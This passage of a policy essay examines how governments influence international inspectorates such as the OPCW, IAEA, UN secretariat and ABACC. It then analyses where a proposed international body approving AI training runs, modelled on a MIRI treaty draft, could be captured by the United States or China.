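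The attribution mandate has outlasted Russia's resistance. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* shows that in October 2026 the secretariat, now led by the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, was still sending the Council progress reports on the 2018 decision.

### Is the top post the main prize?

| Method | What it cost the state using it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the head (United States, 2002) | A three-month campaign, an adverse judgment, about a fifth of the damages | Everyone, since the OPCW published each country's vote |
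| Lending staff (United States, 1990s) | Trust in UNSCOM, and with it some chance of an earlier return to Iraq | Almost nobody until officials talked |
| Threatening dues | Little, if members give in | Delegates, with only hints in public |
| Leaving (United States, 2026) | A vote, posts and later leverage | Everyone |
| Blocking decisions (Russia, from 2017) | A run of public defeats, and isolation among members | Everyone |

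Secrecy doesn't reliably protect the state that uses it. The antennas were the best hidden method, yet they did the most lasting harm to the state's own interests, though only because someone revealed them. Successful infiltrations that nobody disclosed would be missing from any list of cases, so the table probably overstates how often staff lending goes wrong. Of the methods on record, threats over dues take the least effort and risk, because they need no vote or agent and a government can deny having made them.

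The top post matters less in these cases than the contests over it suggest. The United States got intelligence from UNSCOM while a Swede and then an Australian led it. Russia could shut down the joint investigation in Syria because it had a veto in the Security Council, but it failed to block the OPCW's 2018 decision because it lacked the votes. A Russian director-general could not have overturned that decision, but might have staffed the resulting investigation slowly or read its mandate narrowly.

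Washington still spent three months campaigning against Bustani, because an executive head can act without waiting for a majority. The head can invite a new member to join, insist on equal access for inspectors, or refuse to hire a government's candidate. Great powers therefore have good reason to keep out a head who will act against them. That was the aim of the campaigns against Bustani and ElBaradei, neither of which put an American in the post or tried to. A technician with access to the equipment, or a reliable third of the votes in the governing organ, does more to help a state steer an inspectorate from day to day than having its own national as director-general.

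## Can a secretariat be built that rival powers both trust?

A great power that cannot run an international body usually tries to keep its rivals from running it. To reassure each side, governments have picked heads from smaller countries, shared out staff posts by formula and limited how long officials may stay. Brazil and Argentina, former rivals, set up an agency in which each inspects the other. The Soviet Union once proposed that three people lead the UN jointly.

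### A head from a smaller state

Massoud (2026), in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*, describes an unwritten rule that keeps nationals of the Security Council's five permanent members out of the UN's top job. The nine secretaries-general so far have come from Norway, Sweden, Burma, Austria, Peru, Egypt, Ghana, South Korea and Portugal. If a national of one of the five held the post, the other four would assume that the secretary-general was working for that country's government.

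The rule has no legal force, and the veto matters more. Any of the five permanent members can block a candidate, so the winner is someone all five can tolerate. That person may not be independent of them, especially near the end of a first term, because a secretary-general who wants another term must avoid offending any of the five. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, although the other 14 Council members supported him. China vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria 16 times when he sought a third term in 1981, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*.

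Coming from a small state does not guarantee acceptance either. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that, in the tenth straw poll, at least one permanent member opposed each of the four leading candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Two also opposed Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana, one opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and three opposed Grossi of Argentina. Some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general might serve as caretaker. Nationals of permanent members customarily hold several of those posts, so a deadlock over neutral candidates could briefly put a great power's national in charge.

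The UN has also tried to loosen the tie between candidates and their home governments. For this race, according to the Hindustan Times, governments could nominate foreign nationals for the first time, and two Ecuadorians entered without Ecuador's nomination. At the ITU, a sitting official needs the home government's nomination to run again. A candidate nominated by a foreign government still owes something to that government, but the home government can no longer end a career by withholding its nomination.

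### Khrushchev's three heads

The Soviet Union lost confidence in the first two UN secretaries-general, Trygve Lie of Norway and Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden. It stopped dealing with Lie after he supported the UN's intervention in Korea. It turned against Hammarskjöld in 1960 over the Congo, where UN troops had gone to restore order after independence, because it thought he was helping the West against the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba.

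On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the UN General Assembly that a three-person executive should replace the secretary-general, with one member each for the Western, socialist and neutral states. People called the plan the "troika". The next year Khrushchev explained to the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men".

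Critics of the troika objected that its three equal heads would have to agree before doing anything. The Soviet Union could already veto decisions in the Security Council. Under the troika it could also have stopped the secretariat from carrying out decisions that the Council or the Assembly had already made. In September 1961, a week after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on his way to Congo ceasefire talks, John F. Kennedy told the Assembly that the plan would "replace order with anarchy, action with paralysis, confidence with confusion". Jawaharlal Nehru of India, whose country would have belonged to the neutral third, also thought a divided executive could not function. Khrushchev could not force the change, because it needed an amendment to the UN Charter, which every permanent member must ratify.

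The Soviet Union made a similar proposal for an inspectorate in March 1961, at talks on a nuclear test ban. It asked for a council of three to replace the single administrator in earlier drafts. The council could have acted only if all three members agreed, so the Soviet member could have blocked an inspection of a suspicious tremor on Soviet soil. The United States and Britain refused. The treaty that the three countries signed in 1963 had no inspectorate and left each side to detect the other's tests with its own instruments.

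Indochina already had something close to the troika. The 1954 Geneva agreements put India, Canada and Poland on a commission to supervise the ceasefire in Vietnam. It could settle many matters by majority, but it needed unanimity on violations that might restart the war. The Canadian and Polish members often split along Cold War lines, and the fighting resumed while the commission was still in place. A single commissioner could hardly have prevented the war, but he could have reported what he saw without needing a Polish or Canadian colleague's consent.

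The dispute at the UN ended in a compromise. In November 1961 the General Assembly made U Thant of Burma acting secretary-general, and he agreed to consult a small group of senior advisers that included an American and a Soviet citizen. This gave the Soviet Union someone close to him who could hear what was going on and object early. The advisers had no veto, so he could still act when they disagreed.

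### Independence or balance

Hammarskjöld answered Khrushchev's remark about neutral men in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961. He conceded that officials have sympathies, but argued that they can still do their jobs by rules that do not depend on those sympathies. His argument supports an independent staff, whose members have secure contracts and do not need a government's goodwill to get their next job. Khrushchev instead wanted balance, with each rival having its own people on the staff.

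A body can combine merit-based career hiring with national balance, but more of one tends to mean less of the other. If it hires on merit alone and keeps people for a whole career, nationals of the countries that joined early and have the best universities will dominate the staff. Bryntsev, Sawe and Sibahi (1981) reported in *Application of the Principle of Equitable Geographical Distribution of the Staff* that in October 1946 about 80% of the UN's internationally recruited headquarters staff came from North America and Western Europe. Nationals of three countries held two thirds of the posts, and 17 of the 51 members had none. A government outside the dominant group had little reason to believe that the staff was neutral, however honest the individuals were.

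To correct an imbalance of nationalities, a body has to recruit by nationality, and some governments supply only people whom they have chosen and expect to get back. Because governments can count each country's nationals but can't measure loyalty, a state that suspects the secretariat will ask for posts, even if better protection for the whole staff would do more to prevent bias. UNMOVIC employed its own staff rather than using people supplied by governments, but it still depended on the permanent members' support.

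### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN has a target for how many staff each country should have, which it calls a "desirable range". It introduced the system in 1948, using only each country's budget contribution, and added membership and population in 1962. The United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reforms* (2014) shows how the calculation worked in June 2014. It started with 3,500 professional posts paid for from the regular budget, leaving out language staff, and divided them in three ways. China's share came out as follows:

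| Factor | Posts to share out | How the UN shares them | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership (40%) | 1,400 | Equally among 193 members | 7.25 |
| Population (5%) | 175 | By share of world population | 34.03 |
| Contribution (55%) | 1,925 | By share of the regular budget | 99.10 |
| Midpoint | | | 140.38 |

The UN generally allows 15% above or below a country's midpoint. For China, 15% was 21.06 posts, so its range was 119 to 161. It had 71 people in such posts, 48 below the minimum. For a small country, 15% would be about one post, so the UN allows at least 4.8 posts either way and never sets the maximum below 14. Afghanistan, with a midpoint of 8.11, had a range of 3 to 14.

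China's shortfall is weak evidence that the UN was keeping Chinese nationals out, since Japan, a close American ally, was 103 posts short, more than twice as many. Kenya had 35 people against a maximum of 14, probably because the UN has a large office in Nairobi. Recruitment depends on politics, but also on who applies, which languages they speak and whether the salary is attractive at home.

The formula also makes a fast-growing country look under-represented for years. China's contribution rose from about 5% of the regular budget in 2014 to 12% in 2019. If everything else in the 2014 calculation had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the midpoint of its range from 140 to about 272. Other countries' ranges would have shrunk, because the total is fixed, but the UN does not dismiss staff whose countries are over their limit. Canada and Italy were over theirs in 2014.

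The ranges have little effect on who gets hired. In 1978 the Assembly asked for 40% of vacancies to go to nationals of countries with too few staff or none. Bryntsev and his fellow inspectors found that these nationals got 21.4% of vacancies in 1979 and 20.8% in 1980, while nationals of over-represented countries got 30.7% and then 38.3%. *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations* (Badache, 2022) reports a similar account from a UN official, who had never known a recruitment to slow down or stop because a country already had too many staff.

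The ranges also cover only a minority of staff and ignore rank. In 2018 they applied to 3,107 of the UN Secretariat's 13,069 professional staff, and a junior analyst counted the same as a director. A diplomat whose country was well within its range complained to Badache that none of its nationals held a senior post. A rival power could likewise fall within its range and have none of its nationals among the officials who settle a finding.

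### Senior posts that stay with one country

The General Assembly has tried to stop states from keeping senior posts for their own nationals. In 1978 it asked the secretary-general to treat no post as the "exclusive preserve" of any state. In 1992 it added that, "as a general rule", a senior official should not be succeeded by someone of the same nationality.

The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, counted 30 senior posts that more than one national of the same country had held since 2007. Americans had 13 of them and Britons five. Eight Americans in a row have led UNICEF, the UN children's fund, since 1947, and six have led the World Food Programme since 1992. In some of the 30 posts, people from other countries served in between, so these are not strict cases of one national succeeding another. The count also includes a few posts outside the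 UN Secretariat. The 23 within it make up about 15% of the Secretariat's senior posts, but 11 of them concerned peace operations, where governments have the most at stake.

According to the Center, Ban Ki-moon allocated several of the most prominent posts to particular countries when he took office as secretary-general in 2007, and António Guterres kept the arrangement. In September 2024 the UN's members repeated the promise of no national monopolies on posts in their Pact for the Future. The next month Guterres chose Tom Fletcher, a former British ambassador, to run the UN's humanitarian office. Fletcher was the sixth Briton in a row to hold the post, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*.

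The secretary-general makes these appointments, and following the rule puts him at odds with the permanent members, whose support he needs for his own job and for the UN's work. The words "as a general rule" let him make exceptions, and he faces no penalty when he does. The ITU's rule that its five top officials must come from five countries works better because it applies during the election, so a second candidate from the same country cannot win.

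The great powers' hold on these posts may make all five readier to work with the UN, because each has a compatriot running an important part of it, much as Moscow got an adviser beside U Thant. But it shuts out even the best candidates from other countries.

### Fixed terms and rotation

Permanent contracts protect independence, but Bryntsev and his colleagues listed them among the obstacles to a balance of nationalities on the staff. People who joined when a few Western countries dominated the UN could stay until retirement, which left fewer places for others. Bryntsev was a Soviet inspector whose government had long favoured fixed terms, but his reasoning is still correct.

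Countries that rely on fixed terms can lose posts when those terms end, as the Soviet Union might when one of its officials went home. So in 1980 the Assembly allowed the secretary-general to replace such staff with people of the same nationality where their country's representation would otherwise fall. This exception was hard to reconcile with the Assembly's 1978 instruction that no post should belong to one state.

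Two technical inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW, have gone further than the UN by normally limiting professional staff to about seven years. This regularly opens places to nationals of other countries and keeps any one official from controlling an issue for decades. But the agencies also lose people just when they have become most useful. A strict rotation rule causes, at fixed intervals, the same kind of loss that Iran caused the IAEA by refusing its veteran inspectors.

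Rotation also affects loyalty. A fixed term protects an official from early removal, as the tribunal in José Bustani's case stressed, but that protection weakens as the term nears its end. An inspector in the sixth year of a seven-year term is looking for work, and the most likely employer may be the ministry or laboratory he came from.

There is little evidence on how much expertise is lost to these rules. Badache cites a study by Christensen, van den Bekerom and van der Voet of the European Commission's recruitment competitions from 1958 to 2015. When new countries joined, the Commission held competitions that took account of geography, and these put less emphasis on specialist knowledge. This bears on quotas more than on rotation, and the Commission may have wanted generalists anyway, to bring in officials from new members quickly. An agency that needs people who understand centrifuge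 cascades would have less room to relax its standards.

### Does a mixed staff make governments trust a body?

Badache, a political scientist in Geneva, interviewed 46 diplomats, UN staff members and personnel specialists to find out why governments care about representation on the UN's staff. Diplomats from large contributors said countries that pay should have their people on the staff. Those from smaller states said membership alone gave them a right to take part. Both groups thought a staff drawn from many countries made the UN fairer, and some interviewees said it brought local knowledge that officials from a few rich countries would lack. A personnel specialist said an organisation staffed by only five countries might look as if those five ran it.

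UN officials know this and choose their teams for meetings with delegations accordingly. One official from the political department said it needed to show governments that it was not "the tool or the instrument of anyone". A visibly mixed team sends that message regardless of how its members have acted.

Most of the diplomats did not know exactly how many of their nationals worked for the UN Secretariat, but they knew how many held its top two ranks. This suggests that governments find a handful of senior posts more reassuring than a formula covering thousands of ordinary ones. It also helps explain why the secretary-general breaks the succession rule more readily for the great powers than for other states.

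These interviews show what diplomats say they value, but not whether representation changes what they do. Badache asked about a principle already written into the UN Charter, so few diplomats would have dismissed it. She also acknowledges that it is hard to separate a belief that the UN is legitimate from satisfaction at having compatriots there. A useful test for an inspectorate would be whether governments accept unwelcome findings more readily when its staff is of mixed nationality. Iran called the IAEA's 2025 report political even though seven Iranians are on the agency's professional staff.

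### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) divides its posts between its member states more evenly than any UN body. The two countries created it in 1991 to check that neither diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its governing commission has four members, two from each country. Its secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and 11 support staff. The top two officers, the secretary and deputy secretary, swap roles every year.

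Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites for ABACC, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Each government nominates its own inspectors and the commission appoints them. They work in their countries' nuclear industries and join ABACC only for particular missions, so they depend on employers with a stake in the results. This falls far short of the independence that the IAEA's oath requires. ABACC can tolerate it because an Argentine who favours Argentina has no reason to overlook missing Brazilian uranium.

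In 2024 ABACC listed 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and called up 55 of them. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check facility designs. ABACC reports 119 inspections for 2025. Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities in 2024, but inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil that year and 156 in Argentina. One reason was that Brazil was moving spent fuel from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage, which needed inspectors on site almost continuously for months. The staffing formula gives the two countries equal posts but lets inspectors work where the risk is.

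ABACC concluded in 2024, as usual, that both countries had kept their promises. But two governments on good terms could also agree to ignore each other's lapses, and exchanging inspectors would not stop them. The IAEA provides an outside check. Under an agreement with the two countries and ABACC, in force since 1994, it inspects the same facilities, often jointly with ABACC, and can draw its own conclusions. The two agencies share equipment, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries.

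ABACC's clean record therefore deserves some credit, but nobody has seen it handle a serious accusation. If the commission's two Argentines and two Brazilians disagreed over one, they could deadlock, as the three heads Khrushchev proposed might have. As a last resort, the 1991 treaty lets either country suspend or end the agreement after a serious breach by the other.

### What Argentina and Brazil had that the United States and China lack

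Argentina and Brazil had built trust before they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and both returned to civilian rule within the next five years. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's uranium enrichment plants, which both countries had built in secret. By the time ABACC's inspectors arrived, Argentine and Brazilian officials had known one another for a decade. The United States and China have no comparable history of opening their most sensitive laboratories to each other.

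Neither Brazil nor Argentina had a nuclear weapon or a decisive lead when they set up ABACC, so neither gave up much by accepting equal posts and equal access. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips to keep a lead, and Washington could see an agency built on equal terms as giving up that lead. ABACC's use of industry employees as inspectors would also be harder to copy, because employees of American AI companies would be inspecting their Chinese competitors' data centres, and vice versa.

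Argentina and Brazil also faced outside pressure to cooperate. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to sell them nuclear technology. ABACC helped them reassure other countries on terms they had designed themselves. No outside group of states has similar leverage over both Washington and Beijing, and no established agency could check their inspections, as the IAEA checks ABACC's, and detect an agreement to be lenient with each other.

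Friendship may not be essential, though. From 1988, under a treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched an American plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years, outliving the Soviet Union, and needed no shared secretariat because each side employed its own inspectors and drew its own conclusions. It worked for counting missiles that both sides had agreed to ban, but neither these inspectors nor ABACC had to decide whether to let the other side do something. When an evenly split body has to give permission and cannot agree, the applicant is left waiting.

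## Where could a body that approves AI compute use be captured?

No international body decides which AI workloads may run on which chips, and governments lack the will to create one, even according to the fullest plan for such a body. The plan nevertheless specifies who would head the body, who would review applications and who could overrule the staff. Governments have begun to compete over AI bodies with much weaker powers.

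### The MIRI draft

The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, sets out a treaty article by article. The treaty would stop anyone from building such AI by controlling the chips needed to train it. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would not.

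Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The Council appoints a director-general to run the secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Council can also recall the director-general, but it makes these decisions only by consensus. Neither power could therefore force out a director-general over the other's objection. The United States was able to push José Bustani out of the OPCW in 2002 because the votes of a third of the members were enough to dismiss him. But the consensus rule would also let one power keep a bad director-general in office until the term ends, and a director-general who wants a second term would have to satisfy both powers.

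The director-general could create and disband technical divisions, and could exempt activities that seem safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology. In an emergency, the director-general could change the FLOP limits for thirty days before the Council has to agree. The ITU's secretary-general has no comparable powers, and even the IAEA's director general cannot rewrite the rules that inspectors apply.

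Despite these powers, the international staff would not have the final say on a training run. An inspector representing the United States and another representing China would have to be at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either could withhold approval or demand changes. This would apply everywhere, so an Indian company training a model in India would need the consent of an American and a Chinese official. Each member state would also send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict. The United States and China would supply auditors to work inside organisations whose research comes close to the forbidden kind.

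These people would be more like the specialists governments lent to UNSCOM than like IAEA staff. The article that sets up the secretariat contains no oath of independence or rule on geographical distribution.

Only the Council's members would pay for the body, so either founder could slow it down by paying late. A shortage of money could leave posts unfilled, as it has at the IAEA. The agency reported that 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. Over those two years, 249 staff left and 175 joined. Similar vacancies at a body with a queue of applications would immediately slow its reviews.

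Other plans would need a different kind of staff. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects but did not discuss who would work there. Scher and colleagues list national licensing of AI developers among the alternatives, along with a single project that several governments would run together. A joint project would own its chips, and its secretariat would allocate computing time as a physics laboratory allocates time on a particle accelerator. Governments would still compete for its posts, but its staff would have less reason to read a rival's code.

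The MIRI draft models its Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. The Council starts with two members, each of which can veto any decision the secretariat makes. The draft follows the IAEA more closely in its inspections and confidentiality rules than in how it divides power among members.

### Three AI bodies, three sets of members

China has founded an independent intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon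 among the founders, and describes the project as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. No G7 country is among the founders named in news reports.

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places over five years for developing countries, the kind of offer that wins support in elections where each state has one vote.

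WAICO has a headquarters, founding members and broad aims, but the published accounts of its agreement mention no power to approve training runs or inspect chips. They also do not name a head or explain how it will recruit. Its location alone will probably affect its staff, as the IAEA's location in Vienna seems to have done.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence in an annual report, the first of which was due for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese experts. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach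 of the UN's mandate, although it has no power to give orders. The United States would presumably object much more strongly to a UN body that could stop an American training run.

The two powers have also started talking directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the announcement in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. In the two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments make nearly the same promises, to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

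The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

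Even an incident channel would probably need some technical staff, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for alerts. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said in a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

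### One application from filing to approval

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model to help find new drugs. The run needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which falls in the MIRI draft's approval band. The company has 800 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as a unit of computing power. By their figures, 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so 800 would finish this run in about a week.

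The Chinese government files the application, which must include all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Staff decide whether the file is complete, and they can ask for any further document they want. They can also refuse the run solely because they think they have too little access to the data.

The ITU's radio bureau does similar work when it receives a satellite filing, and the date it receives a complete filing affects the operator's priority over later applicants. A compute-approval body could easily copy the checklist and the date stamp. But the ITU also publishes its filings, which lets rivals see how the bureau treats them, and a compute-approval body could not do the same because nobody would agree to publish training code.

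Intake is therefore a good place to obstruct a run quietly. One extra request that takes three weeks to answer would delay the company for three times as long as the run itself takes, and no official would have refused anything. The draft sets no deadline for approving a run, although it gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint about its conduct and 24 hours to open a suspected site.

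The MIRI draft forbids frontier development, so delay would matter more in a body that allowed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with methods six months newer needs about 42% less computing for the same result. A reviewer who held up one country's projects for half a year could set that country back significantly without ever recording a refusal.

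Next, staff classify the run. The draft lets the director-general presume approval for safe, specialised uses such as medical technology, and the Shanghai company would say its model qualifies. But a model trained on all the chemical literature may also be good at many other things. Whoever classifies the model as specialised or general therefore also decides how much scrutiny it gets.

The chair of an ITU study group makes a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a draft standard as routine. The precedent applies well to a compute-approval body, including the weakness that a classification rarely looks like a decision. Other governments can at least read the draft and object at the ITU, whereas at a compute-approval body they might not see enough of the file to know that they should object.

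Classification also covers techniques, since runs in the approval band may use only methods on a list that the secretariat maintains. If the list omitted a method that Chinese laboratories commonly use, their applications would fail while similar American ones passed, and the rule would still look neutral. Standards committees could in principle supply the definitions, but SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, has mostly produced texts on vocabulary and management, so the secretariat would have to write its own tests.

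### What reviewers would learn

Reviewers then read the code to judge whether it uses only approved methods and whether the FLOP estimate is honest. IAEA inspectors also check a state's declaration against what they find on site, but knowing how many kilograms of uranium a plant holds does not help an inspector's country build a better reactor, whereas someone who reads training code may learn how to train a better model. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building and requires a log of who looked at what, but reviewers can still remember what they read.

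The draft partly solves this problem by being strict. If every technique used above 10²² FLOP must come from an approved list, most of the methods in an application will already be familiar. The data may still be valuable, though, and the code may still reveal something about military work. A body that approved new techniques would lose this protection, and its reviewers would see what a rival most wants to know.

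Qualified reviewers would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They counted 2,708 people credited in the reports or announcements of six leading models, all made by American or Chinese companies. The American models account for 2,164 of those names, or 80%, and the Chinese models for 544. France, India or Brazil could supply good computer scientists, but very few people who have trained a model at this scale.

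A reviewer would often come from a company that competes with the applicant. Nationality would be a weaker guide than usual to a reviewer's interests, because many people at American laboratories are not American, and SC 42's first chair was an American nominee who worked for Huawei. The body might have to check employers as well as nationalities, and perhaps make reviewers wait before they return to industry.

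An applicant's government might also want to refuse particular reviewers, as Iran does with inspectors. The draft lets an inspected state do this for challenge inspections, in which a team visits a site that another member suspects. If states could also do so in routine reviews, the Chinese government could exclude the reviewers who best understood the Shanghai company's methods.

### Saying yes or no

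Older international bodies offer the least guidance on how the approval decision itself could be captured. The IAEA reports whether states keep their commitments, but national regulators decide which reactors may operate. The ITU's radio bureau is a closer precedent because it judges individual filings and governments can appeal its findings.

Under the MIRI draft, the Shanghai company needs both inspectors' signatures. If the American inspector refuses, China can take the dispute to the Executive Council, but the Council decides by consensus, so the refusal stands unless the United States agrees to lift it. Council members' individual vetoes don't help, because they can cancel an approval but can't replace a missing signature. At the OPCW, states that had failed in the Security Council could take the question of Syria to a conference without vetoes, but a company refused under the draft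 would have no other body to appeal to.

Because inspectors must be physically present, a government could stop a run without explicitly refusing it, simply by not sending one. Scher and colleagues compare this constant oversight to that of American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. But one government employs the meat inspectors and has no interest in closing the plants, whereas the absent inspector of an AI run might work for the applicant's main competitor.

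### Watching the run and reporting a breach

If both inspectors sign, monitoring begins. The draft allows cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads to check that the results match. The IAEA already monitors this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals. Its methods would work well for checking that chips are still there and switched off when they should be. They would be much less useful for working out what a busy chip is computing, because a seal shows only that nobody opened a container. Whoever installs monitoring equipment can also use it to spy, as happened in Iraq with the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations, and a data centre holds far more worth stealing than the sites monitored there.

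If monitoring of the Shanghai run shows "worrisome" abilities or behaviour at any point, the secretariat can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it thinks they are safe. IAEA inspectors cannot switch off a reactor, so there is no record of how international staff would use such a power. The power to define the class seems riskier than the power to stop one run. A pause on models trained mostly on Chinese text, for instance, would affect few American companies, whatever reason the staff gave.

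Finally, the staff might find the company using its chips for something it did not declare. The MIRI draft goes further than the IAEA statute's duty to pass on reports of a breach, but only for the United States and China. The secretariat must give them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, so it could not withhold raw data from either. Other members would get much less. The director-general may share detailed information with them, or with the public, if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a test that relies heavily on one person's judgement.

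Under the MIRI draft, a formal finding needs the Council's consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be found in violation without its own vote. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. But the draft's Council must agree before an inspection can begin, so a founding member can block a visit to its own territory.

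The staff's wording could therefore matter more than any formal verdict. The draft allows a state to act alone on "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. Iranian officials said the IAEA's 2025 report gave their country's attackers a pretext. An official who described a run as "consistent with" a forbidden project, where a colleague would have written "unexplained", might give a government the justification it wanted.

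### Three reviewers drawn at random

Now suppose that the body drew three reviewers at random from its own staff instead of using the MIRI draft's national inspectors. Assume this staff had the same mix of nationalities as the IAEA's regular professionals in June 2025. According to the IAEA, 33.1% of its professionals came from Western Europe and 11.0% from North America, or 44.1% in total. The chance that at least two of the three reviewers come from those regions is 3 × 0.441² × 0.559 + 0.441³, or about 41%. Chinese nationals made up 3.4% of the IAEA's professionals, so the chance that a panel has no Chinese member is 0.966³, or about 90%.

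| Panel of three | Chance |
|---|---|
| Majority from Western Europe and North America | 41% |
| At least one American | 24% |
| At least one Chinese national | 10% |
| At least one of each | 1.7% |

The Shanghai company could expect nine panels in ten to have no Chinese member. Of all panels, 39% would have both a Western majority and no Chinese member. The US government would also have complaints, since three panels in four would include no American.

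These categories are crude. Western Europe includes Austria, a neutral country that supplies 5.5% of the staff. Without the Austrians in the Western group, the chance of a Western majority falls to about a third. A real body would also draw its reviewers from the few people qualified to read training code, which could make the imbalance much worse. If it recruited in proportion to the 2,708 credited names, about 90% of panels would have a majority from American companies, and half would have nobody from a Chinese one.

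None of this shows bias. A French reviewer might approve every sound Chinese application, and a Chinese reviewer might be stricter than the others to look independent. But the figures do show why the Chinese government would hesitate to accept a refusal from such a body, even if the reviewers were fair. A government that already expects hostile treatment can blame the panel's make-up each time it is refused, and the secretariat has no quick way to prove it wrong.

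Random selection does provide a slow way to detect bias. If chance alone assigns the panels, those with a Western majority and those without one should see similar applications, so a difference in their refusal rates would be evidence of bias. Suppose that panels with a Western majority refused 40% of Chinese applications and the other panels refused 20%. An ordinary statistical test would need about 170 Chinese applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A body that reviewed a few dozen large runs a year might take most of a decade to receive that many, and its members would have decided whether it was biased before then.

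### A seat for each rival

The alternative is to reserve seats, for example one for an American, one for a Chinese national and one for a reviewer from a third country. Both rivals would always have one of their nationals involved, which is roughly what the Soviet Union obtained when U Thant took a Soviet adviser. Who could control the panel's decisions would then depend on the voting rule.

If two votes out of three suffice, the reviewer from the third country decides every case on which the rivals split. The rivals would then compete over who fills that seat, much as the great powers argue over which third-country national should lead the IAEA. One remedy would be to draw the third reviewer at random from a list that both sides had already accepted. The MIRI draft has lists of this kind for challenge inspections.

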